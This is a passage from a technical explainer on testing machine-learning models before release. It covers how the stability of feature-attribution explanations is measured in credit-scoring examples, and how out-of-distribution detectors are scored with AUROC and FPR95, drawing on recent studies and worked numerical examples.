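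The new guidance still covers conventional AI, such as a credit-scoring model, but not generative or agentic AI, according to Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* quotes the regulators' reason, which is that generative and agentic models are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance therefore gives a bank that uses an LLM to answer customers neither a pass mark nor general advice on model risk.

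A different law, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires creditors to give reasons for refusing a loan. Under the official interpretation of Regulation B, which implements the act, the reasons must accurately describe the factors that the creditor actually considered or scored. They must therefore be faithful, but they do not have to be stable, so both notices in the loan example could have been lawful even though their main reasons differed.

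The same interpretation leaves the choice of method open. It describes two acceptable ones, both of which look for the factors where the applicant fell furthest below an average. The average can come from applicants who scored at or slightly above the approval line, or from all applicants. With invented averages for the hypothetical lender, the two methods give different answers for the applicant with a debt share of 40.5%:

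| | Income | Debt | Late payments | Top reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant's points | −4 | −25 | −20 | |
| Average just above the approval line | −3 | −11 | −5 | |
| Gap to that average | 1 | 14 | 15 | late payments |
| Average of all applicants | −2 | −5 | −3 | |
| Gap to that average | 2 | 20 | 17 | debt |

A lender could choose one method and set a stability gate for it. But if the lender later switched to the other method, the top reason could change for many applicants even though neither the model nor their applications had changed. A stability gate would therefore have to specify the comparison group as well as the size of the perturbation.

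### What companies do without a rule

Some developers use the two checks together voluntarily. ML-On-Rails, a 2024 protocol for protecting machine-learning models inside larger software systems, includes both OOD detection and explainability among its safeguards. These safeguards work while the model is in use, and a developer can install them without making release depend on how well they perform. The same is true of an Amazon monitoring tool that raises an alarm when a model's attributions drift too far.

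In a 2026 survey, practitioners ranked robustness among the most important qualities of machine-learning components and explainability among the least important. If that holds more widely, few teams are likely to add a gate on explanation stability unless a customer or regulator asks for one. The ranking is weaker evidence about OOD detection, because a team can pursue robustness by training on more varied data without building a detector.

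Maiorano describes a release gate for a marketing assistant that includes neither check. Its five measurements cover whether the assistant completes its tasks, keeps track of the research context, responds quickly enough, passes safety tests and supports its answers with sources. The last is the closest to an explanation, since a user can follow a citation to see where a claim comes from. But this kind of test checks whether an answer has a source, so an assistant could pass by attaching a suitable source to an answer it produced in some other way.

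## How is the stability of an explanation measured?

A team measures the stability of an explanation in five steps:

1. Choose an explanation method, such as SHAP or LIME.
2. Make perturbed copies of each test input.
3. Run the model and the explanation method on every copy.
4. Score how far each new explanation differs from the original one.
5. Combine the scores, first over the copies of one input and then over all the inputs.

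The choice of perturbations affects the result. *Measuring the Fragility of Trust* (Văduva, Oprea and Bâra, 2026) imitates the noise in business records by adding a random error to each number, typically about 3% of its value. For the hypothetical lender, this could turn a debt share of 40.5% into 41.7%, which is realistic, but it could also turn two late payments into 2.06, which no applicant can have. The method leaves categories, such as the purpose of a loan, unchanged. In one of the paper's datasets, which consists of German loan applications, 13 of the 20 features are categories.

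### How far the numbers move

In the formulas below, φ(x) is the list of attributions for an input x, and ‖ ‖ is the size of a list of numbers (the root of the sum of their squares). Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, divide the change in the explanation by the change in the input. The local Lipschitz ratio is the largest value this takes for any altered input x′ within a small distance ε:

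L(x) = max ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖, where ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε

For data made up of categories, they take x′ only from other real cases in the test set.

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, leave out the division. Their maximum sensitivity is the largest change in the explanation within a distance r:

S(x) = max ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖, where ‖x − x′‖ ≤ r

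A team can estimate the largest change in an explanation by trying random points near the input, though it may miss the point where the explanation changes most. An explanation that is the same for every input gets a perfect score of zero, as Yeh and colleagues point out, but it is useless.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola don't give an ideal value for their ratio, because a reasonable value depends on the purpose of the explanation. The ratio also depends on scale, so it changes if the lender records income in thousands of dollars instead of dollars. A team therefore can't simply reuse a pass mark from another dataset.

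### Whether the order changes

A refused applicant sees a short list of reasons, so other measures compare rankings. Let A be the set of the k features with the largest attributions before the perturbation, and B the same set afterwards:

- Top-k overlap is |A ∩ B| / k, the share of the top features that stay in the set. *Perturbing Inputs for Fragile Interpretations in Deep Natural Language Processing* (2021) uses it with k equal to half the words in a sentence.
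- Jaccard similarity is |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|, which divides by the number of features in either set. If two of the top three features stay, the overlap is 2/3 but the Jaccard similarity is 2/4, so a pass mark has to state which one it uses.
- The top-feature flip rate is the share of comparisons in which the feature with the largest attribution changes.

These measures can disagree even in a small example. Suppose the lender switches to a more complex model with four features and tests one refused applicant using three perturbed copies. The size of each perturbation is based on the assumption that every feature ranges from 0 to 1.

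| | Size of perturbation | Late payments | Debt | Income | Account age |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | | −20 | −19 | −6 | −5 |
| Copy A | 0.10 | −28 | −25 | −6 | −5 |
| Copy B | 0.01 | −19 | −20 | −6 | −5 |
| Copy C | 0.05 | −20 | −19 | −5 | −6 |

For copy A, two attributions change, by 8 and 6 points, so the explanation moves by √(8² + 6²) = 10. The other results follow in the same way:

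| Measure | Copy A | Copy B | Copy C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in explanation | 10 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Change divided by size of perturbation | 100 | 141 | 28 |
| Top reason flips | no | yes | no |
| Top-3 overlap | 1 | 1 | 0.67 |

Copy A scores worst on maximum sensitivity, although the applicant would get the same reasons in the same order. Copy B scores worst on the Lipschitz ratio and is the only copy that changes the top reason. Copy C scores worst on top-3 overlap.

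Spearman's rank correlation, which compares two complete rankings, is 0.8 for both copy B and copy C, because each swaps one pair of neighbors. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of rank-biased overlap that averages the overlap of the top-1, top-2 and longer lists, giving the shorter lists more weight. This measure distinguishes the two copies, with 0.75 for copy B and 0.95 for copy C. A lender that sends out only the main reason would care most about the flip rate, while one that lists three reasons might prefer top-3 overlap.

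### Average change and worst change

The Lipschitz ratio and maximum sensitivity describe the worst perturbation, whereas a flip rate is an average. Suppose the lender tests 1,000 refusals with 20 copies each and finds a flip rate of 5%. This could mean that 50 applicants get a different top reason on every copy and the other 950 never do, or that every applicant gets a different top reason on exactly one copy. Both results would just pass a gate that requires the top reason to stay the same in 95% of comparisons. Under a gate that counts the applicants whose top reason never changes, the first result would score 95% and the second would score zero.

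The worst case a team finds also depends on how hard it searches. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola used an optimization program to search for bad perturbations. In one photograph of a dog, it found a mostly invisible change that moved the model's probability only from 0.7308 to 0.7307 but made the saliency map look very different. *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (2017) found on 1,000 images that the direction in which explanations change fastest is roughly at right angles to the direction in which predictions change fastest. Watching the predictions would therefore give little warning that an explanation had changed. Random perturbations are the more realistic test for ordinary data-entry errors, but a deliberate search is more informative if someone might manipulate an explanation.

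### Three things that can vary

An explanation can also change when the input stays the same, for example because the explanation method uses random sampling. SHAP often takes its reference values from a random sample of other cases. Hwang and colleagues kept a credit model and an applicant fixed and drew a new sample of 100 cases for each run. In one example, the top three reasons for a refusal changed from credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration in the first run to savings, checking account and credit history in the second.

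Văduva and colleagues give a very different impression of the same German credit data, reporting a stability score of 0.97 out of 1 for one model. They perturbed the input and used a version of SHAP that calculates exact values for decision trees. Hwang and colleagues did not perturb the input, and their example uses a neural network. Saying that SHAP is stable on a dataset therefore means little without specifying what varied.

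Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, also study the sampling. They run the explanation method 50 times on the same input and record the range of values each feature gets. The order of two features is reliable if their ranges hardly overlap. The method's k-stability is the length of the longest list of top features in which every pair passes this check. With a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, SHAP did at least as well as LIME on 74% to 100% of the inputs, depending on the dataset. On two of the four datasets, SHAP's values were nearly identical in every run. Conti and colleagues used the same background dataset for both methods, whereas Hwang and colleagues drew a new one for each run, which probably explains much of the difference.

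More sampling reduces the noise but takes more computing time. With 100 background cases, Hwang and colleagues needed about 24 hours on one graphics processor to explain 9,000 applicants once, and a stability test requires several runs.

The training can vary as well. The 100 credit models in *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management*, which differ only in the random seed, learned from 30,000 credit card accounts in Taiwan. The seed determined which accounts and features went into each decision tree. For each model, the study averaged the size of every feature's SHAP values over the accounts and ranked the 79 features. It then measured the agreement between the rankings with Kendall's W:

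W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n))

Here n is the number of features and m the number of rankings. S is the sum of the squared differences between each feature's rank total and the average rank total. W is 1 if all the rankings are identical and close to 0 if there is no overall agreement among them.

W was 0.98 for all the features, 0.93 for the top five and 0.34 for six features of middling importance. The study picked those six because their ranks varied the most, so 0.34 is not typical of middling features. Still, a gate on the overall W would have missed their instability. One of the six, a repayment indicator, had 25 different ranks between 15 and 61. The credit limit ranked first in 96 of the 100 models and second in the other four.

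These figures average each feature's importance over many accounts, so they do not measure how often the main reason for refusing one person changed. A feature of middling importance overall can be decisive for an individual. The study recommends extra stability tests before a lender cites such a feature to customers as a reason.

In *Evaluating the stability of model explanations in instance-dependent cost-sensitive credit scoring*, Ballegeer, Bogaert and Benoit (2025) tested stability by varying the training data, drawing 25 samples for each of several default rates between 1% and 30%. Models that weight each error by the money at stake had less stable SHAP and LIME rankings than ordinary models, especially when defaults were rare.

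For a single model that stays in use, changes in the input and the sampling matter most. A lender that retrains its model every quarter also has to consider the effect of retraining. Hwang and colleagues found that retraining generally changed explanations more than sampling did on small datasets, and less on large ones. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* cautions that different attributions are not conclusive evidence that two models work differently.

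### CIES and the weighting of ranks

Văduva and colleagues propose the Credibility Index via Explanation Stability (CIES), which gives changes in the most important features more weight. (Amazon's monitoring tool does something similar with a ranking score called NDCG, and raises an alarm below 0.90.) The weight of a feature is 1 divided by its rank in the original explanation, rescaled so that all the weights add up to 1. With 20 features, the top five carry 63.5% of the weight, compared with 25% if all features counted equally. The score for one input is:

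CIES(x) = max(0, 1 − D / M)

M is the weighted sum of the sizes of the original attributions. D is the weighted sum of the changes in the attributions, averaged over the perturbed copies.

For the four-feature example, the weights are 0.48, 0.24, 0.16 and 0.12, which gives M = 15.72. The weighted change is 5.28 for copy A, 0.72 for copy B and 0.28 for copy C. Separately, the copies would score 0.66, 0.95 and 0.98, and the CIES for all three is 0.87. Copy B scores almost perfectly even though its top reason flips, because CIES measures how far the numbers move, not whether their order changes. A team that wants to prevent flips should also measure the flip rate.

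Văduva and colleagues tested CIES on customer churn, credit risk and staff turnover, with a random forest and three boosted models, which build decision trees one after another to correct earlier errors. They also turned the Lipschitz ratio into a score of 1/(1 + L), so that higher is better for both measures. The averages were:

| Model | CIES | Score from the largest ratio | Score from the average ratio |
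|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| CatBoost | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.49 |
| LightGBM | 0.86 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| XGBoost | 0.85 | 0.16 | 0.29 |

CatBoost is almost level with the random forest by CIES but far behind by the Lipschitz ratio. Văduva and colleagues attribute this to erratic attributions for minor features, which have little weight in CIES. This seems to be at most a small part of the explanation, because in their own results CatBoost still scores 0.89 and XGBoost 0.77 when CIES weights all features equally. The scale of the attributions may matter more. By default, the SHAP software for tree models gives attributions for a random forest in probabilities and those for boosted models in log-odds, which tend to be larger numbers. If the experiment used the defaults, the boosted models would have higher ratios for that reason alone. CIES divides by the size of the original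 explanation, so the scale cancels out.

The choice of weighting can still decide whether a model passes. All five weighting schemes ranked the four models in the same order on average. But with a pass mark of 0.80, XGBoost would fail with equal weights (0.77) and pass with CIES (0.85). Averages can also hide very unstable cases. One LightGBM model predicted which employees would leave with 87% accuracy and had an average CIES of 0.70, but scores for individual employees went as low as 0.

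An explanation may be stable only because the model's output barely changes. For the random forest, CIES had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the stability of the predicted probability. The correlation was weaker for the boosted models, between 0.33 and 0.44.

### Workday's comparison of language models

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems*, measured flip rates for models that sort texts into categories. The researchers work at Workday, a human resources and finance software company. They report that auditors there had objected to some explanations because correcting a typo changed the stated reason for a risk flag.

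They used leave-one-out explanations, which need no access to the inside of the model. The importance of a word is the drop in the model's confidence when that word is missing:

importance of word i = P(ŷ | x) − P(ŷ | x without word i)

Here ŷ is the category the model predicts for the full text. A text of n words takes n + 1 runs of the model.

The study compares two encoders, BERT and RoBERTa, with four decoders from the Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 families. The encoders read a text as a whole and assign a category directly. The decoders are LLMs that generate text, so the researchers prompted them for the category and recorded the probability of each possible answer. All six are open models from 2024 or earlier.

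The texts were short film comments (SST-2), news items (AG News) and full film reviews (IMDB). For each of the 18 combinations of model and dataset, the researchers took 200 texts and applied 18 perturbations to each, giving 64,800 cases. To perturb the texts, they swapped or deleted letters, deleted or shuffled words, replaced words with synonyms, and translated texts into German and back.

| Model | Parameters | Flip rate | Flip rate, same prediction | Top-5 Jaccard | Predictions unchanged |
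|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 110 million | 0.475 | 0.471 | 0.62 | 99.2% |
| RoBERTa | 125 million | 0.465 | 0.465 | 0.60 | 100% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 7 billion | 0.147 | 0.125 | 0.85 | 96.1% |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 0.150 | 0.133 | 0.85 | 96.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 14 billion | 0.119 | 0.105 | 0.87 | 96.8% |
| Llama 3.1 | 70 billion | 0.083 | 0.075 | 0.89 | 98.5% |

Flip rates averaged 0.470 for the encoders and 0.125 for the decoders. When the researchers counted only cases where the prediction stayed the same, the averages were 0.468 and 0.110. This control matters because an explanation should change when the prediction does. If a model first calls a review positive and then negative, a new top word in the explanation is not a fault. The encoders almost never changed their predictions, so prediction changes cannot explain their high flip rates.

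The gap between encoders and decoders depended heavily on the perturbation. Deleting words produced flip rates of 0.834 for the encoders and 0.198 for the decoders, while synonyms and back-translation produced rates of 0.03 or less for both model types. Some flips are unavoidable, because deleting a fifth of the words at random removes the original top word about one time in five. Across the study's three severities (5%, 10% and 20%), such removals alone could account for about half of the decoders' flips under word deletion.

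Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison does not separate the effect of architecture from that of size. The smallest decoder has 56 times as many parameters as the larger encoder, and among the decoders the flip rate falls as size increases. A large encoder might do just as well as the decoders. Testing one, or a decoder with about 100 million parameters, would help separate the two effects.

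The tie-breaking rule could also favor the decoders. The study's example of such a rule is to pick the leftmost of several equally important words. When a model is so confident that removing any single word leaves the probability at practically 100%, every word has an importance of about zero. If the words tie exactly, the rule picks the first word both before and after the perturbation, and the explanation counts as stable although it contains no information. The researchers mention extreme confidence as a concern, but reporting how often ties occurred would rule out this problem, whereas checking that the prediction stayed the same does not.

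The more stable explanations also cost more to produce. An explanation from a 7- or 8-billion-parameter decoder costs about 64 times as much as one from BERT, and one from the 70-billion-parameter model costs about 636 times as much. That may be affordable for a test before release but not for every text afterwards.

### Soft stability

In *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025) use "stability" differently. They treat an explanation as a selection of features, such as the most important quarter of an image, and blank out the rest. Then they restore a few of the blanked-out features and check whether the prediction stays the same. In one example, the model recognized a loggerhead sea turtle from only the parts of a photograph that LIME selected, but predicted "coral reef" when three more parts were restored.

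An explanation is hard-stable with radius r if no addition of up to r features changes the prediction. Soft stability is the share of such additions that leave the prediction unchanged:

τ(r) = P(prediction from the selection plus up to r random features = prediction from the selection alone)

A team can estimate τ by trying N random additions. If N ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²), the estimate is within ε of the true value with probability at least 1 − δ. A margin of 5 percentage points at 95% confidence requires 738 additions for each explanation, regardless of the model or the number of features. If 59 random additions in a row leave the prediction unchanged, the team can be 95% confident that at most 5% of all such additions would change it. This guarantee is weaker than hard stability, which allows no exceptions.

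On images, LIME and SHAP selections had higher soft stability than gradient-based ones, and all were more stable than random selections. On text, the methods were harder to tell apart.

The guarantee covers the model's prediction for one fixed selection of features. Checking it doesn't involve perturbing the input or rerunning the explanation method. In the original loan example, the two main reasons for the applicant with a debt share of 40.5% are debt and late payments. With those two features, the score is 35 using the reference income and 31 using the applicant's real income. The lender refuses either way, so the soft stability is a perfect 1. But lowering the debt share by one percentage point changes the main reason from debt to late payments.

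## How does an out-of-distribution detector work, and how is it scored?

An OOD detector scores how familiar each input looks and flags those that score below the alarm threshold. Some detectors score unfamiliarity instead and flag high scores. Most research on detectors concerns image classifiers, and many methods reuse numbers that a trained classifier already computes. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 detectors, of which five use only the classifier's final output and ten use the network's internal description of the image.

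### Scores from the classifier's output

A classifier first computes one number for each class, called a logit, and then turns the logits into probabilities with the softmax formula. With logits ℓ₁ to ℓ<sub>C</sub>, the probability of class c is:

p<sub>c</sub> = exp(ℓ<sub>c</sub>) / (exp(ℓ₁) + … + exp(ℓ<sub>C</sub>))

The simplest detector uses the largest of these probabilities, the maximum softmax probability (MSP), as its familiarity score, because a classifier should be less confident on images unlike those it was trained on.

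MSP does not reflect the overall size of the logits. Suppose a classifier for dogs, cats and horses gives one photograph the logits (4, 1, 0) and another the logits (14, 11, 10). For the first, the probability of "dog" is 54.6 / (54.6 + 2.7 + 1) = 0.94. The second photograph's logits are each 10 higher, which multiplies every term in the fraction by the same factor, so the probability is again 0.94. MSP therefore rates the two photographs as equally familiar.

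The energy score keeps the information that MSP loses. Wang, Qiu and Huang (2026), in *What Information Matters?*, give the formula:

E(x) = −log(exp(ℓ₁) + … + exp(ℓ<sub>C</sub>))

The two photographs have energies (E) of −4.07 and −14.07. Low energy means a familiar input, so the familiarity score is −E, or 4.07 for the first photograph and 14.07 for the second. An energy detector that flags scores below 6 would flag the first and accept the second.

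This works only if familiar images get large logits, and ordinary training doesn't guarantee that. The usual training loss depends only on the probabilities, and adding 10 to every logit leaves those unchanged. An accurate classifier can therefore still produce energy scores that are unreliable for telling familiar images from unfamiliar ones.

### Scores from distances

Just before computing the logits, the network represents the image as a list of numbers called features. ResNet-50, a widely used image network, has 2,048 of them. Images of the same class tend to have similar features, so an image whose features are far from those of every class is probably out-of-distribution.

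The Mahalanobis detector measures this distance as follows:

1. From the training images, compute the average features μ<sub>c</sub> of each class and a covariance matrix Σ, which records how much the features vary within a class and how they vary together.
2. For a new image with features φ, compute the squared distance to each class: d<sub>c</sub> = (φ − μ<sub>c</sub>)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ − μ<sub>c</sub>).
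3. Take the smallest of these distances. The larger it is, the less familiar the image.

The distance uses a covariance matrix because the same gap can be ordinary for one feature and very unusual for another. Suppose a network has two uncorrelated features, whose standard deviations within a class are 2 and 0.5. An image that differs from the class average by 3 in only the first feature has a squared distance of (3/2)² = 2.25. An image that differs by 2 in only the second has a squared distance of (2/0.5)² = 16, so it is much more unusual even though its plain distance is smaller. A recent version, Mahalanobis++, rescales every feature vector to the same length before these calculations.

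A nearest-neighbor detector keeps the features of the training images. Its score is the distance from the new image to the k-th closest training image, where the team chooses k. Unlike the Mahalanobis detector, it does not assume that each class forms a single cloud around its average. Suppose the class "boat" consists of canoes, with a value near −5 for some feature, and ships, with a value near 5. The average is about 0, where there are no boats. A Mahalanobis detector would score an image with a value of 0 as a typical boat, while a nearest-neighbor detector would measure a distance of about 5 to the closest boats.

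The drawback is that this takes much more storage. ImageNet, the standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, has 1,281,167 training images. Keeping the ResNet-50 features of all of them means storing 2.6 billion numbers, compared with about 6 million for the averages and the covariance matrix.

### Setting the alarm threshold

To set the threshold, a team usually scores familiar inputs that it held back from training and takes the 5th percentile of the scores. With 1,000 held-back images, the threshold is roughly the 50th lowest score, and the detector accepts the 95% of images that score above it. Using the training images instead would give a misleading threshold, because networks tend to fit them more closely than new images. With a nearest-neighbor detector, each training image would even be its own closest neighbor, at a distance of zero.

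This procedure needs no OOD data. It fixes the rate of false alarms at about 5%, provided that familiar inputs continue to resemble the held-back ones, but it doesn't limit the rate of misses, which can vary widely. In results from Rozumnyi and colleagues, a system with the same network, detector (Mahalanobis++) and threshold throughout wrongly accepted 5.8% of the unfamiliar images in OpenImage-O, 16.9% in NINCO, and 65.0% in their own collection, Fi-ImageNet-1k.

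Fi-ImageNet-1k consists of 655 images from ImageNet's validation set that belong to none of its 1,000 classes. One shows a Denison barb, a small freshwater fish, which ImageNet labeled an electric ray. A team that tested its detector only on OpenImage-O would expect it to miss about one unfamiliar image in 17, but the detector would miss about two in three on images like the barb.

### AUROC and FPR95

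The two most common measures in the literature are AUROC and FPR95. AUROC is the probability that the detector ranks a random familiar input as more familiar than a random OOD one. FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts when the alarm threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar inputs.

Both are easy to work out by counting. Suppose the hypothetical lender tests a detector on 20 familiar and 20 unfamiliar applications, with these familiarity scores:

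| Score | 1 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar applications | 0 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| Unfamiliar applications | 12 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 1 | 0 |

There are 20 × 20 = 400 pairs of one familiar and one unfamiliar application. The 15 familiar ones with a score of 9 beat all 20 unfamiliar ones, which makes 300 correctly ordered pairs. The other five familiar ones beat only the 12 with a score of 1, which makes 60 more. The AUROC is therefore 360/400 = 0.90. (A tie would count as half a pair.)

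To calculate FPR95, the lender sets the cutoff so that it accepts 19 of the 20 familiar applications, which here means a score of 5 or more. Eight of the 20 unfamiliar applications also score 5 or more, so FPR95 is 40%.

A second detector could rank 18 familiar applications above all the unfamiliar ones and the other two below all the unfamiliar ones. It would also order 360 pairs correctly, so its AUROC would be 0.90 too. But to accept 19 familiar applications, it would have to accept at least one of the bottom two, and therefore every unfamiliar application, since they all score higher. Its FPR95 would be 100%.

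AUROC summarizes performance over all possible thresholds, but a deployed detector uses only one. The lender's earlier pass mark, which allowed 5% false alarms and 10% misses, amounts to an FPR95 of at most 10%. A detector with an AUROC of 0.995 can still only just meet it. If 10% of the unfamiliar files outrank the lowest 5% of the familiar ones, only 0.5% of all pairs are in the wrong order, but FPR95 is at the 10% limit.

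Neither measure depends on how common unfamiliar inputs are, although that determines what share of the alarms are false.

### Two meanings of FPR95

FPR stands for "false positive rate", and researchers disagree about which inputs are the positives. If familiar inputs are the positives, FPR95 has the meaning given above. If OOD inputs are the positives, the threshold is set so that the detector catches 95% of them, and FPR95 is the share of familiar inputs that it wrongly flags.

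In the lender's test, catching 19 of the 20 unfamiliar applications with the first detector means flagging every score of 6 or less, which also flags five familiar applications. The second detector flags only its two misplaced ones:

| | AUROC | OOD inputs accepted when 95% of familiar ones are accepted | Familiar inputs flagged when 95% of OOD ones are caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| First detector | 0.90 | 40% | 25% |
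| Second detector | 0.90 | 100% | 10% |

Whether the first detector is better depends on which class is defined as positive. AUROC avoids this problem, because swapping the positives and negatives leaves the order of each pair unchanged.

*Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (2023) notes that studies cite one another but switch between the two definitions without explaining why. Even successive versions of the same benchmark differ on which inputs count as positives. *OpenOOD* (2022) uses familiar inputs, while *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) uses OOD inputs.

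The mismatch probably explains some differences between published results. *AOE* (2026), which follows the OpenOOD v1.5 protocol, tests MSP on a classifier for CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. On OOD images similar to those classes, it reports an AUROC of 0.80 and an FPR95 of 55%. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (Lee and Kang, 2026), which states that it counts accepted OOD images, reports a similar AUROC of 0.78 but an FPR95 of 79%. The two papers also used different networks, so the definition may not account for the whole gap.

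For a release gate, counting accepted OOD inputs makes more sense because this definition of FPR95 takes its threshold from familiar data, which the team has before release. The other definition takes its threshold from the OOD test set, and the unfamiliar inputs that arrive later may have quite different scores. Under either definition, FPR95 describes performance at one threshold, as Zhang, Yang and colleagues point out, so it is not threshold-free.

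### Current results on images

Benchmarks usually separate near from far OOD data. Near OOD images resemble the known classes, which should make them harder to detect (Urrea-Castaño, Segura-Kunsagi and colleagues, 2025, *DCV-ROOD Evaluation Framework*). For a classifier of dog breeds, a photo of a breed outside its known classes would be near OOD, and a photo of a brick wall would be far OOD.

Lee and Kang tested 11 detectors on the OpenOOD v1.5 data for ImageNet, averaging the results over 11 publicly available classifiers. FPR95 here is the share of OOD images accepted:

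| Detector | Near AUROC | Near FPR95 | Far AUROC | Far FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.77 | 73% | 0.85 | 54% |
| Energy | 0.72 | 73% | 0.79 | 57% |
| Nearest neighbors | 0.76 | 77% | 0.90 | 44% |
| Mahalanobis++ | 0.80 | 64% | 0.92 | 34% |
| VarRatio | 0.82 | 60% | 0.94 | 29% |

The nearest-neighbor result is somewhat inflated because Lee and Kang chose the best k for each network using the test data. Their own score, VarRatio, combines the distance to the nearest class with the variance of the distances to all classes. The idea is that a familiar image is close to one class and far from the rest, while an unfamiliar one may be about equally far from all of them.

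On average, none of these detectors comes close to the lender's pass mark of 10%. VarRatio accepts 29% of far images despite its high AUROC of 0.94 on them.

Near images are harder than far ones in this table partly because of how the ImageNet groups were defined. Zhang, Yang and colleagues found it hard to define the two groups by content, so they grouped the datasets by how well detectors performed on them. The CIFAR-100 groups do follow content, and there Lee and Kang found that MSP did slightly worse on far images (0.75) than on near ones (0.78). Mahalanobis++ did better on far images (0.81) than on near ones (0.75), as expected.

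AUROC also varies widely between classifiers, which the averages don't show. For the energy score, it ranged from 0.53, hardly better than guessing, to 0.90. Energy has the lowest average AUROC in the table for both near and far images, but on the older ResNet-50 it scores 0.89 on far images, compared with 0.85 for MSP, according to *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026). A team therefore can't pick a detector from a published ranking without testing it on its own model.

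Stronger networks help a good deal on some test sets. On NINCO, one of the two near collections, Rozumnyi and colleagues found that the best detector for ResNet-50 accepted 59% of the images, while the best for EVA02-L, a newer and larger network, accepted 17%. On Fi-ImageNet-1k, the best detector for each of the eight ImageNet-trained networks still accepted at least 64%. All these figures are optimistic because they come from choosing the best of 21 detectors after seeing the results.

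AUROC and FPR95 can also rank test sets differently by difficulty. For EVA02-L, the best AUROC was 0.84 on Fi-ImageNet-1k and 0.83 on another collection, IN1k-OOD, which makes Fi-ImageNet-1k look marginally easier. But the best FPR95, where lower is better, was 65% on Fi-ImageNet-1k and 48% on IN1k-OOD, which makes Fi-ImageNet-1k look harder.

Models that match images with text allow another kind of detector. The team lists the names of the known classes and adds a second list of things outside them. With a(x, t) for how well image x matches name t, the familiarity score is:

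s(x) = (sum of a(x, t) over known names) / (sum of a(x, t) over both lists)

An image that matches "Denison barb" better than any known class gets a low score, but only if that name is on the list. Rozumnyi and colleagues had a language model name 20 close relatives of each ImageNet class. The best matching model then accepted 51% of the images in Fi-ImageNet-1k. When they gave it the correct names of the unfamiliar objects, it accepted only 6%. The model could evidently recognize most of the objects, so the weak point was predicting which unfamiliar objects would appear.

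Outside image recognition, the same methods can fail altogether. *MOOD* (2026) tested detectors on models that predict material properties, in 264 settings. Every detector not trained on labeled examples had a median AUROC within 0.01 of chance.

### Detection delay and OOD-RL-Bench

Unlike an image classifier, which handles one input at a time, a robot or an aircraft receives a stream of readings, and an alarm that comes too late may be useless. In *OOD-RL-Bench*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) measured the delay before an alarm, along with AUROC and a version of FPR95. They trained a controller by trial and error to land a simulated spacecraft, then introduced faults such as noisy sensors, a stuck engine, or larger-than-expected movements.

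Eight detectors were fitted to 30 normal flights and tested on 20 flights for each of nine faults. Flights lasted up to 500 steps and faults began at step 166, which left up to 334 steps to detect them. If a detector never raised an alarm, its delay was recorded as 334 steps.

The choice of familiar data matters because a landing changes as it goes on. One detector, based on how quickly similar flight paths diverge, separated early steps from late ones with an AUROC of 0.81 even in flights with no fault. Comparing steps before and after a fault would have counted this as detecting the fault. Mittag and colleagues therefore compared each step after the fault with the same step of a normal flight, and the detector's average AUROC fell from 0.90 to 0.54.

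The following table shows results for five of the eight detectors, averaged over the nine faults. False alarms are the share of normal steps flagged when the threshold catches 95% of the faulty ones. This is the version of FPR95 that treats OOD inputs as the positives.

| Detector | What it uses | AUROC | False alarms | Average delay in steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEDM | Error in predicting the next state from the current state and action | 0.87 | 38% | 272 |
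| Time-series features | Averages, trends and similar summaries of recent steps | 0.84 | 38% | 49 |
| Density estimate | How common similar states were in normal flights | 0.73 | 61% | 163 |
| Mahalanobis | Distance from the average normal state | 0.65 | 74% | 109 |
| CUSUM | Accumulated deviation from normal | 0.50 | 81% | 146 |

The probabilistic ensemble dynamics model (PEDM) has the best AUROC and, by a tiny margin, the fewest false alarms. The same detector is also best on both measures for eight of the nine faults. But PEDM is the slowest of the eight detectors to raise an alarm. When the faulty spacecraft moved further at each step than it should have, PEDM took 297 steps on average to raise an alarm, while the time-series detector took 27 and had almost as good an AUROC (0.90 against 0.93). When the same fault affected only steps on which the main engine fired, PEDM raised no alarm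 before the end of any flight.

Mittag and colleagues attribute PEDM's slowness to its alarm threshold. For most detectors, they set the threshold at a high percentile of the scores from normal flights. PEDM's threshold was the highest score in its held-back normal data, so a single odd reading could raise it. PEDM's scores usually rose after a fault but often stayed below the threshold. The measured delays therefore depend on the threshold rules as well as the detectors. A fair comparison would set each threshold so that every detector had the same rate of false alarms on normal flights.

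Without that condition, a short delay can just mean that a detector raises alarms often. A detector that flags 5% of steps at random raises its first alarm after about 20 steps on average, sooner than the time-series detector did in this experiment. CUSUM was the fastest detector for the fault that affected only main-engine steps, but its AUROC of 0.47 was slightly worse than guessing.

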